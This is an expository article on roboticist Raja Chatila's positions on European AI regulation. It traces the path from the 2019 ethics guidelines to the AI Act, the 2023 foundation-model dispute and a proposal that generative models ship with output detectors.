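# Raja Chatila on European AI regulation and the AI Act

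## From voluntary guidelines to a call for law, 2018–2021

Raja Chatila is a roboticist and professor emeritus at Sorbonne University who advises public bodies on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. He sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (the expert group) from 2018 to 2020, and was a member of the French digital ethics committee, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN). From 2020 to 2023 he co-chaired the Responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. He has also chaired the AI ethics initiative of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, according to his speaker profile, AI Governance Workshop's *Raja Chatila*.

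Over the same years the European Union moved from advice to law. In April 2019 the expert group published its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that binds those who supply AI systems in the EU or use them professionally. The EU adopted it in 2024. Chatila has discussed this shift in talks and interviews, written about it with co-authors, and belonged to committees that adopted joint opinions on it. These sources deserve different weight as evidence of his views, because a committee's opinion shows what its members could agree to sign, which may be more or less than any one of them believes.

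### What the expert group produced

The Commission set up the expert group in June 2018 and chose 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), which the group's coordinator wrote in her own name, describes a first draft in December 2018, a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments, and a final text on 8 April 2019. The group worked by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but nobody did. A note on the first page of the guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, so Chatila's signature is evidence that he accepted the document as a whole, but not that he agreed with any particular sentence in it.

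The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. From EU fundamental rights it drew four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from those it derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people keep the ability to make their own decisions and to supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, has a fallback plan and gives accurate, reproducible results.
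3. Privacy and data governance: its makers protect personal data and control data quality and access.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain its outputs, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: its makers avoid unfair bias, make it accessible and consult those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: they take account of its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
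7. Accountability: auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

An assessment list turned each requirement into questions for AI developers and users to ask themselves. The group had hoped to test the list on a few real cases before publication but ran out of time. A revised version followed in July 2020.

The expert group's other main document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019, addressed EU institutions and member states. According to Smuha, the group asked them to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" listed in its guidelines, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. It also asked them to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before deployment for systems with a significant effect on human lives. Within three months of publishing voluntary guidelines, the group,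 which included Chatila, had raised the possibility of legislation, though it was far from demanding it.

### Why guidelines bind nobody

The ethics guidelines are voluntary, and nobody outside a company checks whether it has adopted them. The company uses the assessment list to examine itself, and does not have to publish its answers or act on them. Klöver and Fanta pointed out in *No red lines* in April 2019 that breaching the guidelines has no legal consequences. The seven requirements include redress, but only as something a company should offer. A person whom the company has wronged cannot claim redress in court on the basis of the guidelines.

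Lawyers call such instruments soft law, and the weaknesses of soft law are familiar from other fields. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traces most of them to the lack of direct enforcement: the "good guys" comply and the others do not, and the wording is often too vague to measure compliance. Incomplete participation seems to me the most damaging weakness, because the companies that opt out are likely to include those whose systems most need checking.

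A job application shows the difference that law makes. *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, a 2023 op-ed in Le Point that Chatila signed with five others, opens with two graduates who hold the same degree. Khadija is married with a child, lives in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor district outside Paris, and lists oriental dance among her hobbies. Nicolas lives in the wealthy 7th arrondissement and plays volleyball. Both apply to the same large company, but only Nicolas gets an interview. Khadija learns that recruitment software helped make the selection. The op-ed does not go this far, but the software could have learned from the company's past hires to mark down applicants like her.

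With only the guidelines in place, the software's failure to meet the fairness requirement has no consequences under them. The vendor may or may not have worked through the assessment list before release. Even if it found the bias, it could still sell the product, and the employer had no duty to ask about it. Khadija can still use older anti-discrimination and data protection laws, which apply whatever tool an employer uses. But she would first have to produce facts that point to discrimination, and the evidence is inside a model she has never seen.

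Under the AI Act, recruitment software is a high-risk system, which a company may sell only if the system meets set requirements. Once those requirements apply, the vendor must examine its training data for bias, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the monitoring that follows sale and the new assessment needed if someone substantially modifies the system. The employer must tell Khadija that it is using such a system to help decide on her application. She can ask for an explanation and complain to a public authority, which can demand the vendor's documentation, order the product off the market and fine the vendor.

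Law of this kind has gaps too. Vendors of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and the authorities check only later. The Act gives Khadija no claim to compensation, so she would still depend on older law for that. The Act's rules also apply only if the software counts as an "AI system". Chatila and the co-signatories took the need for binding rules as given and focused on this definition. In June 2023 the drafts from the EU's institutions still disagreed on it, and the signatories thought a plainer term such as "algorithmic decision-support system" would give courts a firmer basis for their decisions.

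### Chatila's own case for binding rules

Chatila's earliest known argument for binding AI law under his own name is in "Trustworthy AI", a chapter of Braunschweig and Ghallab's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021). No talk or interview from 2019 or 2020 in which he calls for such law has been found. Seven researchers wrote the chapter, and an opening note attributes each section to one of them, so Chatila's words can be identified. The editors dated their preface December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

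Chatila argues that users trust a computer system when it is dependable, which includes being reliable, safe and secure, among other related properties. Builders of aircraft and power grids have long had methods for establishing dependability. He says developers of machine learning have largely neglected these methods, although their systems are opaque and can be completely wrong. But better techniques are only "one necessary condition". Without a framework to encourage companies to adopt them, or even "impose their adoption", nothing guarantees that commercial products will use them. He notes that other industries rely on technical standards, certification by independent authorities, audits, and regulations that make these compulsory.

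Chatila is arguing here for law as one instrument among several. In the same passage he allows that soft law could lead companies to adopt "virtuous" design practices, and he calls the ethics guidelines perhaps the most relevant set of recommendations. He singles out transparency and accountability as the requirements most directly related to governance. Later in the chapter, Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham takes a much harder line. She writes that companies in a competitive market cannot be relied on to "mark their own ethics homework", and that oversight must be mandatory, with an independent regulator that can investigate and punish. Although Chatila is the chapter's first author, both the argument and its wording are Yeung's.

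In 2023 Chatila answered questions in a filmed hearing for TESaCo, a French research project on emerging technologies. SCAI's notice of the hearing, *Do the same ethical questions arise for AI and Robotics?* (2023), describes its subject and Chatila's career but mentions no view on legislation.

By May 2024, when Anja Kaspersen interviewed him in the Carnegie Council podcast *Beneficial AI*, Chatila was blunter. He said AI should not be an exception, because "almost every technology is framed by regulation", and codes of conduct are "of course not mandatory". His main example was aviation. He argued that passengers board a plane because they trust its manufacturer, and they trust the manufacturer because society imposes a safe development process on it and certifies the result, whereas AI has no equivalent. When aviation was young and dangerous, a crash harmed the people on board, but a company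 can now release an AI model to the whole world at once. Chatila attributed the resistance to regulation to money and geopolitics, since governments see great economic value in AI and do not want to be left behind.

The comparison works well for deciding who should vouch for a product. It helps less in deciding what they should measure, because damage to democracy is harder to count than crashes. Chatila himself raises this difficulty as an objection to risk-based regulation.

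### Metzinger and "ethics washing"

The sharpest early criticism of the guidelines came from a member of the expert group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He had signed the text, then published an op-ed about it on its release. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. He objected to the purpose of the exercise and accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant taking part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. He soon extended the charge to universities. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his view that technology firms were paying for ethics research there to create an illusion of action.

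Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pass as human or otherwise conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that members from industry successfully pressed for the term to be removed from the document, and the final version uses "critical concerns" instead. By the two journalists' count, companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while specialists in ethics held four. Metzinger wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that were later cut, shared Metzinger's disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy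 AI* (2019).

No reply from Chatila to any of this is known. The closest the group came to a reply is Smuha's article. She reports that after the consultation, the group had a small legal task force remove any suggestion from the draft that ethics could replace law, and that the final text states that the guidelines do not aim to deter new regulation. She thought it misplaced to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them and an expert group cannot make law. She argued that law and ethics are both necessary and neither is sufficient. Ethics is still needed because laws can lag behind technology or suit an issue badly.

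Metzinger had also dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can deserve trust. In its revised text, the group addressed this objection by applying "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. Chatila came close to the same position in 2024, without mentioning Metzinger, when he told the Carnegie Council, "I don't trust the plane. I trust this whole process".

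Smuha and Metzinger both had a stake in whether the charge was true, and I think each was partly right. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because the ethics text was running late. This favours Metzinger, since in that case discussing ethics did delay discussing law. The claim that industry stood against everyone else is less well supported, because two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the passage on the risks of far more capable future AI stayed in. If anyone hoped the guidelines would prevent legislation, they did not prevent it for long.

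### The Commission's proposal

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI that raised the possibility of compulsory checks before sale. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They considered the checks the White Paper's strongest proposal but objected to limiting them to high-risk sectors, because a crude split between high and low risk would let harmful products through. They also complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and called the group's few ethicists a "fig leaf".

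The proposal of 21 April 2021 set out four levels of risk and tied them to the provider's intended use for a system. In his August 2025 lecture slides, *Intelligence Artificielle*, Chatila defines risk in the Act as the probability of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm.

| Level of risk | Example | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Prohibited |
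| High | Recruitment software, medical devices | Permitted after a conformity assessment |
| Limited | Chatbots | Permitted if people know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new restrictions |

The levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants is a high-risk system and must also disclose that it is a machine. Rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, came only during the later negotiations.

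Much of the Act's content came from the ethics guidelines, which, as Ferrario notes, it takes into account. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency became legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act covers fairness mainly through a duty to look for bias in data, and accountability through documentation and conformity assessment. Societal and environmental wellbeing has the least legal force, since it is left largely to voluntary codes. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the process in a subtitle as "fuzzy ethics" diffusing into domestic law.

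The Act adopted Metzinger's red lines only in part. It bans social scoring and generally requires AI that deals with people to identify itself. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, but does not cover military systems. Metzinger had not given up on the project. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021) three months after the proposal, he called the basic European idea "goldrichtig", exactly right.

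The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on the proposal in late 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. The two then negotiated a common text with the Commission. Parliament approved that text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations set to apply in stages.

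## Advice on regulating foundation models during the drafting, 2023

The 2021 proposal had left out foundation models, which then caused the most trouble in the negotiations. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Chatila took part in the debate that followed, mostly alongside others. He helped lead the work on a committee opinion in June 2023 and signed two public appeals that November.

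### A model with no intended use

The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk based on their intended use. That works for software with one purpose, but other companies can turn a foundation model into many kinds of products.

Suppose one developer sells access to its model to three companies. One builds a homework helper, another a filter for job applications, and the third a chatbot that suggests diagnoses to patients. Under the 2021 draft, the homework company had to do little beyond telling pupils they were dealing with a machine. The recruitment and medical companies had high-risk systems, which had to meet all the requirements for that category and undergo a conformity assessment. The medical company would usually also need an outside body to check its product. The developer of the model had almost no duties. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*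 criticised the draft for effectively exempting such developers from several requirements.

The companies that had these duties were poorly placed to carry them out. If the model had learned from web pages to associate certain districts with weak job candidates, the recruitment company could test for the bias and filter some of it out, but it could not inspect the original training data or retrain the model. The medical company could not find out why the model sometimes invented a dosage. The same fault could appear in all three products, and only the model's developer could remove it at the source. People could also use a product for something other than its intended use, as when a pupil asks the homework helper about a rash.

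The Council added "general-purpose AI systems" to its version of the Act in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament added foundation models, with duties for their developers.

### What the French digital ethics committee advised

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs, asked the French digital ethics committee (CNPEN) for advice on 20 February 2023. The committee adopted its seventh opinion on 30 June. An annex to the English version, *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023), lists Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum as the working group's three co-rapporteurs. Chatila therefore probably had more influence on the text than most members, but the opinion attributes no passage to him, and its positions are the committee's.

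The group interviewed seven people. Three worked for Google or Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other four for the French state or its public computing agency. The opinion makes ten recommendations on design and research, labelled C, and twelve on governance, labelled G.

The CNPEN opinion's most far-reaching request to the legislator, G7, is that the Act should treat both foundation models on the market and generative AI systems as high-risk. Parliament had stopped short of this, putting foundation models in the part of the Act on high-risk systems but giving them their own specific duties. In its press release, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), the committee is more cautious and says only that it "tends to" consider them high-risk.

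The opinion gives many reasons for concern but does not argue directly for choosing the high-risk class. Generative models mix true and false statements, and users readily attribute knowledge and feelings to them. Large models also show "emergent" behaviours that their designers did not predict. The committee expected more of these as use spread and was most worried about them in critical applications. It wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology and firm enough to protect fundamental rights.

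None of this solves the problem of intended use. The requirements for high-risk systems assume a purpose against which an assessor can judge accuracy, data and oversight, and G7 does not explain what to check in a model without one. G7 is also so broad that the homework helper would have needed a conformity assessment just as the medical chatbot would. The committee did worry about education in particular, and in G5 it advised against introducing generative AI there before studies of its effects on teaching and on learners' cognitive development.

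The opinion is clearer on responsibility. G8 assigns legal responsibility to both the providers of foundation models and those who deploy applications based on them. Moral responsibility extends to the designers and developers. The committee insisted that the machine itself cannot bear any responsibility, even if it sounds like a person.

The committee asked model designers to use good-quality training sources and to test for bias with standardised, freely accessible test sets. It said they should also study emergent behaviour before release, possibly with an independent "red team" that attacks the model to find its faults, and publish the results of both kinds of test on release. Companies and public authorities that adopt generative AI should do so cautiously and keep assessing it (G2). Other governance recommendations concern a French research centre on AI and society, a platform and monitoring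 agency for sharing good and bad practices, and compulsory watermarks in generated text. The committee also wanted legal rules on reusing people's conversations with language models, and guidance from the European Data Protection Board on how the Act fits with data protection law.

#### Open release

The committee was convinced that openness helps the development of language models, because outside researchers can find flaws faster and competitors can enter the market. It cited LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament*, in which research groups and developers warned that the planned rules could stifle open-source work. The committee also took misuse seriously and compared the dilemma to that of publishing dangerous biological research. Its example of GPT-2 shows how hard it is to hold a model back. OpenAI withheld the full version in 2019 for fear of disinformation, but others replicated its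 performance about six months later.

As a compromise, the opinion proposed that releasing an open-source model under a non-commercial licence should not count as placing it on the market, though the designers would still have to meet transparency and evaluation requirements. The distinction would soon have mattered, because Meta's first LLaMA model had a non-commercial licence, but Llama 2, which it released less than three weeks after the committee adopted the opinion, allowed most commercial use. Recommendation G6 adds that open access should depend on the designers' "awareness" of the risks of misuse. A regulator could hardly test for awareness, so it would have to rely on the explicit transparency and evaluation criteria that G6 also calls for.

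#### Over-policing and general AI

In C2 the committee warned designers against "over-policing" their models. It said that restrictions should be proportionate to proven risks, and that designers should not alter a model's language more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons". It observed that filters reflect the values of the people who build and test them, in a process that is neither transparent nor verified. This is a fair concern, but it conflicts with other parts of the opinion. A designer who waits for proof of a risk will act too late on the unpredictable behaviours that the committee feared, and in C7 the committee asked suppliers for more filtering, to stop models from seeming human.

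The committee also distrusted talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. It argued that leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Google were drawing attention away from concrete issues towards an "unattainable but still fascinating horizon", and that this gave them more influence in debates on regulation. The point about lobbying may well be right, but "unattainable" is harder to defend now. Patrick Pérez, who runs the AI laboratory Kyutai, told a French parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields within a year (OPECST, *Où va l'IA*, 2026).

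### The dispute of November 2023

Barrot did not get the advice his government wanted. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reports that in early June, before the opinion was ready, he had said publicly that he did not wish to constrain European companies competing with the American giants. President Macron wanted regulation and innovation to advance together. More than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that the Act could undermine Europe's competitiveness and "technological autonomy", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023). The founders of Mistral AI, a new French developer of foundation models, also signed.

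In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The dispute interrupted the negotiations, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported.

The governments had a serious case, based partly on principle. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware but which nobody regulates for that reason. The comparison fits the original design of the Act, which regulated uses, but it fits the models less well because, unlike a programming language, they contain biases and false information that users cannot inspect.

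The argument about cost is stronger. Testing and documentation cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, so heavy obligations could protect the American companies already in the lead. The think tank Bruegel made this point in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. It supported new obligations but said it was unnecessary to apply all of them to every provider. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, went much further, saying that regulating the models could be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty", according to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame*. O was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral and its public-affairs adviser, as the chair of a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale noted, so he had an interest in the outcome.

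Chatila signed two replies within two days. One was the AI4People Institute's open letter of 26 November, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). It came from Luciano Floridi, who had sat on the expert group with him, and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, with Chatila among the co-signatories. The signatories argued to Macron and the leaders of Germany and Italy that codes of conduct are insufficient "even when mandatory", because it was unclear who would monitor them and companies that invested little in them would gain an advantage over those that took them seriously. They also asked for the Act to be approved "in its original form", which is odd because the original proposal had no rules for foundation models. They presumably meant Parliament's version.

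The next day Le Monde published *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, an op-ed by Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other AI specialists. They named the position of France, Germany and Italy as the main obstacle. They called foundation models notoriously unreliable and said that even their designers did not understand exactly how they work. Placing nearly all the duties on companies that build products with these models, they argued, would be unfair and would harm European innovation. They defended Parliament's version, under which developers would have to manage risks, give intelligible documentation to those further down the chain, and submit their models to tests by independent experts before sale and regularly afterwards.

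This answers Mensch well, because it identifies duties that only the developer can perform. The op-ed's claims about industry are less convincing. The signatories wrote that binding rules would protect manufacturers in fields such as aeronautics and cars, but Airbus and Renault executives had signed the letter against the Act's requirements. The op-ed also predicted, without evidence, that compliance would give European developers a "label of trust" and a competitive advantage. Both sides drew on aviation, and Airbus fits both of their arguments. French leaders admired the industry as one where Europe had caught up with America, while Chatila has used it to show why people trust a certified product.

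The coalition agreed that developers needed binding duties, though its members differed on whether artificial general intelligence was attainable. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, later told French parliamentarians that it could arrive very soon, whereas the committee had called it unattainable.

Chatila is not known to have commented individually on the French government's resistance. In *Intelligence artificielle : quand les Chatbots hallucinent*, an interview from around spring 2023, he explained that ChatGPT reproduces correlations without checking facts, and so mixes true and false information indistinguishably. He thought that citing sources could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and he did not discuss regulation. According to the AI and Society Initiative's *Debate on AI Regulation*, he was due to debate on 14 December 2023 whether the law should cover models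 or only applications, but no record of what he said has been found. He later spoke about regulation in general terms, saying at the April 2026 hearing that enthusiasm for AI must not make people forget their regulatory obligations, particularly those under the AI Act.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The negotiators reached political agreement on 9 December 2023. They kept binding duties and divided them into two tiers. The Spanish presidency of the Council had promoted this approach to put the greatest burden on the largest companies. The final text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

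Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly a thirtieth of that. A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risk, and the Commission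 can designate models below the threshold based on factors such as their capabilities and number of users.

| What the committee asked for | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| High-risk status for marketed foundation models and generative systems (G7) | Separate duties for models; a generative system is high-risk only if its use is |
| Transparency and evaluation for non-commercial open-source releases (G7) | Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they present systemic risk |
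| Legal responsibility for model providers and for deployers (G8) | Duties for both, but no rules on compensation |
| Published results of bias and red-team tests (C5, C8) | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk only, with no general duty to publish results |
| A measure of environmental impact and more transparency about it (G12) | Energy consumption in the documentation for authorities, which need not be public |
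| Research and discussion on adapting copyright law (G11) | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |

The Act is weaker than the opinion on most of these points but stronger on copyright. The two also differ on open source. The committee would have given special treatment to non-commercial licences, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use.

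The developer must now tell the recruitment and medical companies what its model can and cannot do, but those companies still carry the duties for high-risk systems. The homework helper remains lightly regulated unless it does something like grading pupils. If the model passes the threshold, the developer must also look for dangers that could spread through all three products.

The computation threshold gives regulators a quantity to measure, which classifying models without a specific purpose as "high-risk" would not have done. But computation is only a rough measure of danger. The committee had doubted that larger models would always perform better, and expected smaller ones to do well at specialised tasks. Chatila's 2025 lecture slides show systemic risk as a separate block beside the four risk levels. This accurately reflects the structure of the Act, which classifies systems by use and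 the most powerful models by capability and reach.

### The code of practice and enforcement

The Commission published a code of practice for these models on 10 July 2025, after missing a deadline in May. Independent experts wrote its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In his slides, Chatila calls such codes "voluntary". Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must comply with the Act either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and those that refuse, as Meta did, must show it some other way. This legal obligation is the main difference from what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. The code also restores part of what the op-ed's signatories wanted, since it generally commits developers of models with systemic risk to independent external evaluation.

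The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict the models' access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Those powers may be weakest while a model is in development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. In the op-ed he signed in 2023, by contrast, Chatila had supported making developers responsible from the design stage.

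## The proposal that generative models must come with a detector, 2023–2026

Chatila also co-wrote *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in October 2023, a month before he signed the op-ed. The paper proposed that the law should bar developers from releasing a foundation model to the public until they have demonstrated a reliable detector for its output. After release, anyone could use the detector for free to check whether the model had produced a given text or image. Chatila is third among the twelve authors, who also include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The paper does not attribute passages to individuals, and Chatila has made no known statement of his own on the rule.

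Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues first made the proposal in July 2023, in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI. All twelve worked on it with four others, and Chatila co-chaired the working group that supported the project. The report gives its authors' personal opinions, not the Partnership's position.

The July version of the rule covered only new models that advanced the state of the art, while the October version covered any foundation model intended for public use. The wider scope spares regulators from deciding which models are state of the art. The July report based the rule partly on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something. The October version put more weight on practical need. It compared the rule to food labelling, arguing that shoppers have no universal right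 to know what is in their food, but that in particular settings their need justifies the cost of telling them.

The July report also cited a precedent. Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it studied with outside partners how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. People did badly, while purpose-built software was right about 95% of the time on texts of around 200 words. The software's accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI did not make a detector a formal condition of release, and it dropped the staged release process for later models.

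### Why the duty would fall on developers

The proposal is based on the view that readers need to judge AI writing differently from human writing, and does not depend on AI writing being worse. A teacher marking an essay wants to know how much the pupil has learned, and a client reading a lawyer's advice wants to know how carefully the lawyer checked it.

Besides the disclosure duty for chatbots, the draft AI Act required people who spread deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to label them. If a pupil copies an essay from a homework chatbot, the chatbot's disclosure reaches the pupil but not the teacher. Parliament wanted to extend the labelling duty to text. Knott and colleagues welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because readers cannot count on the people who spread AI content to obey the law, and someone running a disinformation campaign certainly will not. Readers therefore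 need a tool that works without the sender's cooperation.

A detector could look for traces of AI in the text itself, but these traces fade as models improve, because developers train models to imitate human writing. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) add in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that anyone who knows what a detector looks for can train a new model to avoid it. Chatila is not one of this follow-up paper's 17 authors, so its further proposals are not evidence of his views.

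The alternative is to build support for detection into the generator, which only its developer can do. In *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content* (2024), Knott gave a second reason for relying on the developer. Only the company sees the user's prompts, so only it can distinguish between an essay that its model wrote from scratch and one that a pupil wrote and asked the model to tidy up.

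This is a good argument for making developers help with detection, but a weaker one for banning release until they do. The threat of a fine, which the EU eventually chose, might be enough to make them help.

### Three methods of detection

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer hides in the model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose the halves are equal and the model picks from the favoured half 70% of the time. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will do so about 50% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the detector would count about 140 favoured tokens instead of 100. Fewer than one human text in ten million would score that high by chance. In a text of 50 tokens, it would count about 35 instead of 25, and about one human text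 in 300 would score as high. Detectors therefore need a certain length of text.

A detector can look for statistical features that the model's text has anyway, such as a high share of words the model rates as likely. The paper lists this among the ways of equipping a generator for detection, but it requires no change to the generator, so the paper's warning that such traces fade applies most to this method.

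With a **private log**, the company keeps a copy of everything its model generates, and the detector searches those copies as a plagiarism checker searches published work. Knott and colleagues thought this method deserved more attention, partly because it seemed to withstand paraphrasing better than watermarks do. They did not discuss the obvious drawback that the company must store whatever its users generate, including private material. A company also cannot log the output of a model that people run on their own computers.

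Under the proposal, the law would require "a reliable detection mechanism" without naming any of these methods, leaving the choice to developers. For a short text, the detector would give a probability that the model wrote it, or no answer if the text was too short to judge. For a longer text, it could mark the suspect passages. A human text would count as AI-generated if it contained a large number of AI suggestions, but not if it contained only a few scattered ones.

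The rule would not cover spell-checkers, simple image editors or models that a developer builds for one client's internal use. It would also exempt the many companies that build products on someone else's model, because the detector for that model would still recognise their output. The proposal left open whether the rule should apply to models already on the market or to code in public repositories.

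### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector can mislead people when AI texts are rare. The figures below illustrate this with a hypothetical batch of 10,000 texts and a detector that catches 99% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | 10% of texts are AI-made | 1% of texts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 990 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
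| Share of alarms that are right | about 92% | 50% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, a teacher who treats every alarm as proof will accuse one innocent pupil for every guilty one. Reducing false alarms helps most here. If the detector caught only 90% of AI texts but flagged 0.1% of human ones, about 90% of its alarms would be right even in the second column.

The problem grows when readers do not know which model might have written a text. Knott and colleagues envisaged a service that would query the detectors for all the popular models at once. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of human texts would be flagged by at least one.

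Chatila and his co-authors accepted that any detector will sometimes mistake human work for AI output and AI output for human work. They wanted developers to test detectors on human and AI samples not used in training, and they left the acceptable error rates to those who interpret the law, since these would change with the technology. The 2024 paper is firmer, giving priority to reducing false alarms, which can damage a person's reputation, and asking for checks on whether they affect some groups more than others.

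### Evasion, cost and open models

People who want to avoid detection can alter a text or image until the detector no longer recognises it, and paraphrasing is quite effective against watermarks. Chatila and his co-authors expected a continuing arms race. They therefore proposed requiring a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context", so that a developer could not rely on a method that others already knew how to defeat. They did not expect perfect detection, but they did not address what should happen if evasion methods improved so much that no reliable detector existed. Read literally, their rule would then block the release of every new foundation model, even if its developer had done everything possible to provide a detector.

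On cost, they suggested that companies could earn advertising revenue from their detectors, smaller developers could build on open-source tools, and governments could fund research. They also noted that going without detectors causes problems, such as extra work for teachers and damage to elections. Developers have their own reason to recognise AI output, because a model that trains on it indiscriminately gets worse.

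That incentive favours a private detector over a public one. The 2024 paper cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had kept a detector for ChatGPT's text unreleased for two years. The tool was reportedly "99.9% effective" on sufficiently long texts, but that figure does not separate missed AI texts from false alarms. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it supported detection and a rival did not. If the report is accurate, it is the best evidence for a common rule, because a company that acted alone would risk losing customers.

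Open-source models are the hardest case, because users can remove the code that supports detection. Knott and colleagues replied that most such models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require later developers to keep the detection support. Enforcers would notice any model that became popular, and police would have to deal with malicious groups by ordinary methods. These measures would probably reach most users but few of those trying to deceive. The 2024 paper goes further, recommending that the open release of new frontier models be prevented. Chatila did not sign that recommendation, and the French digital ethics committee's opinion, which he helped prepare, had favoured openness with conditions.

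### What Article 50(2) requires

The final AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the type of content. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover this duty.

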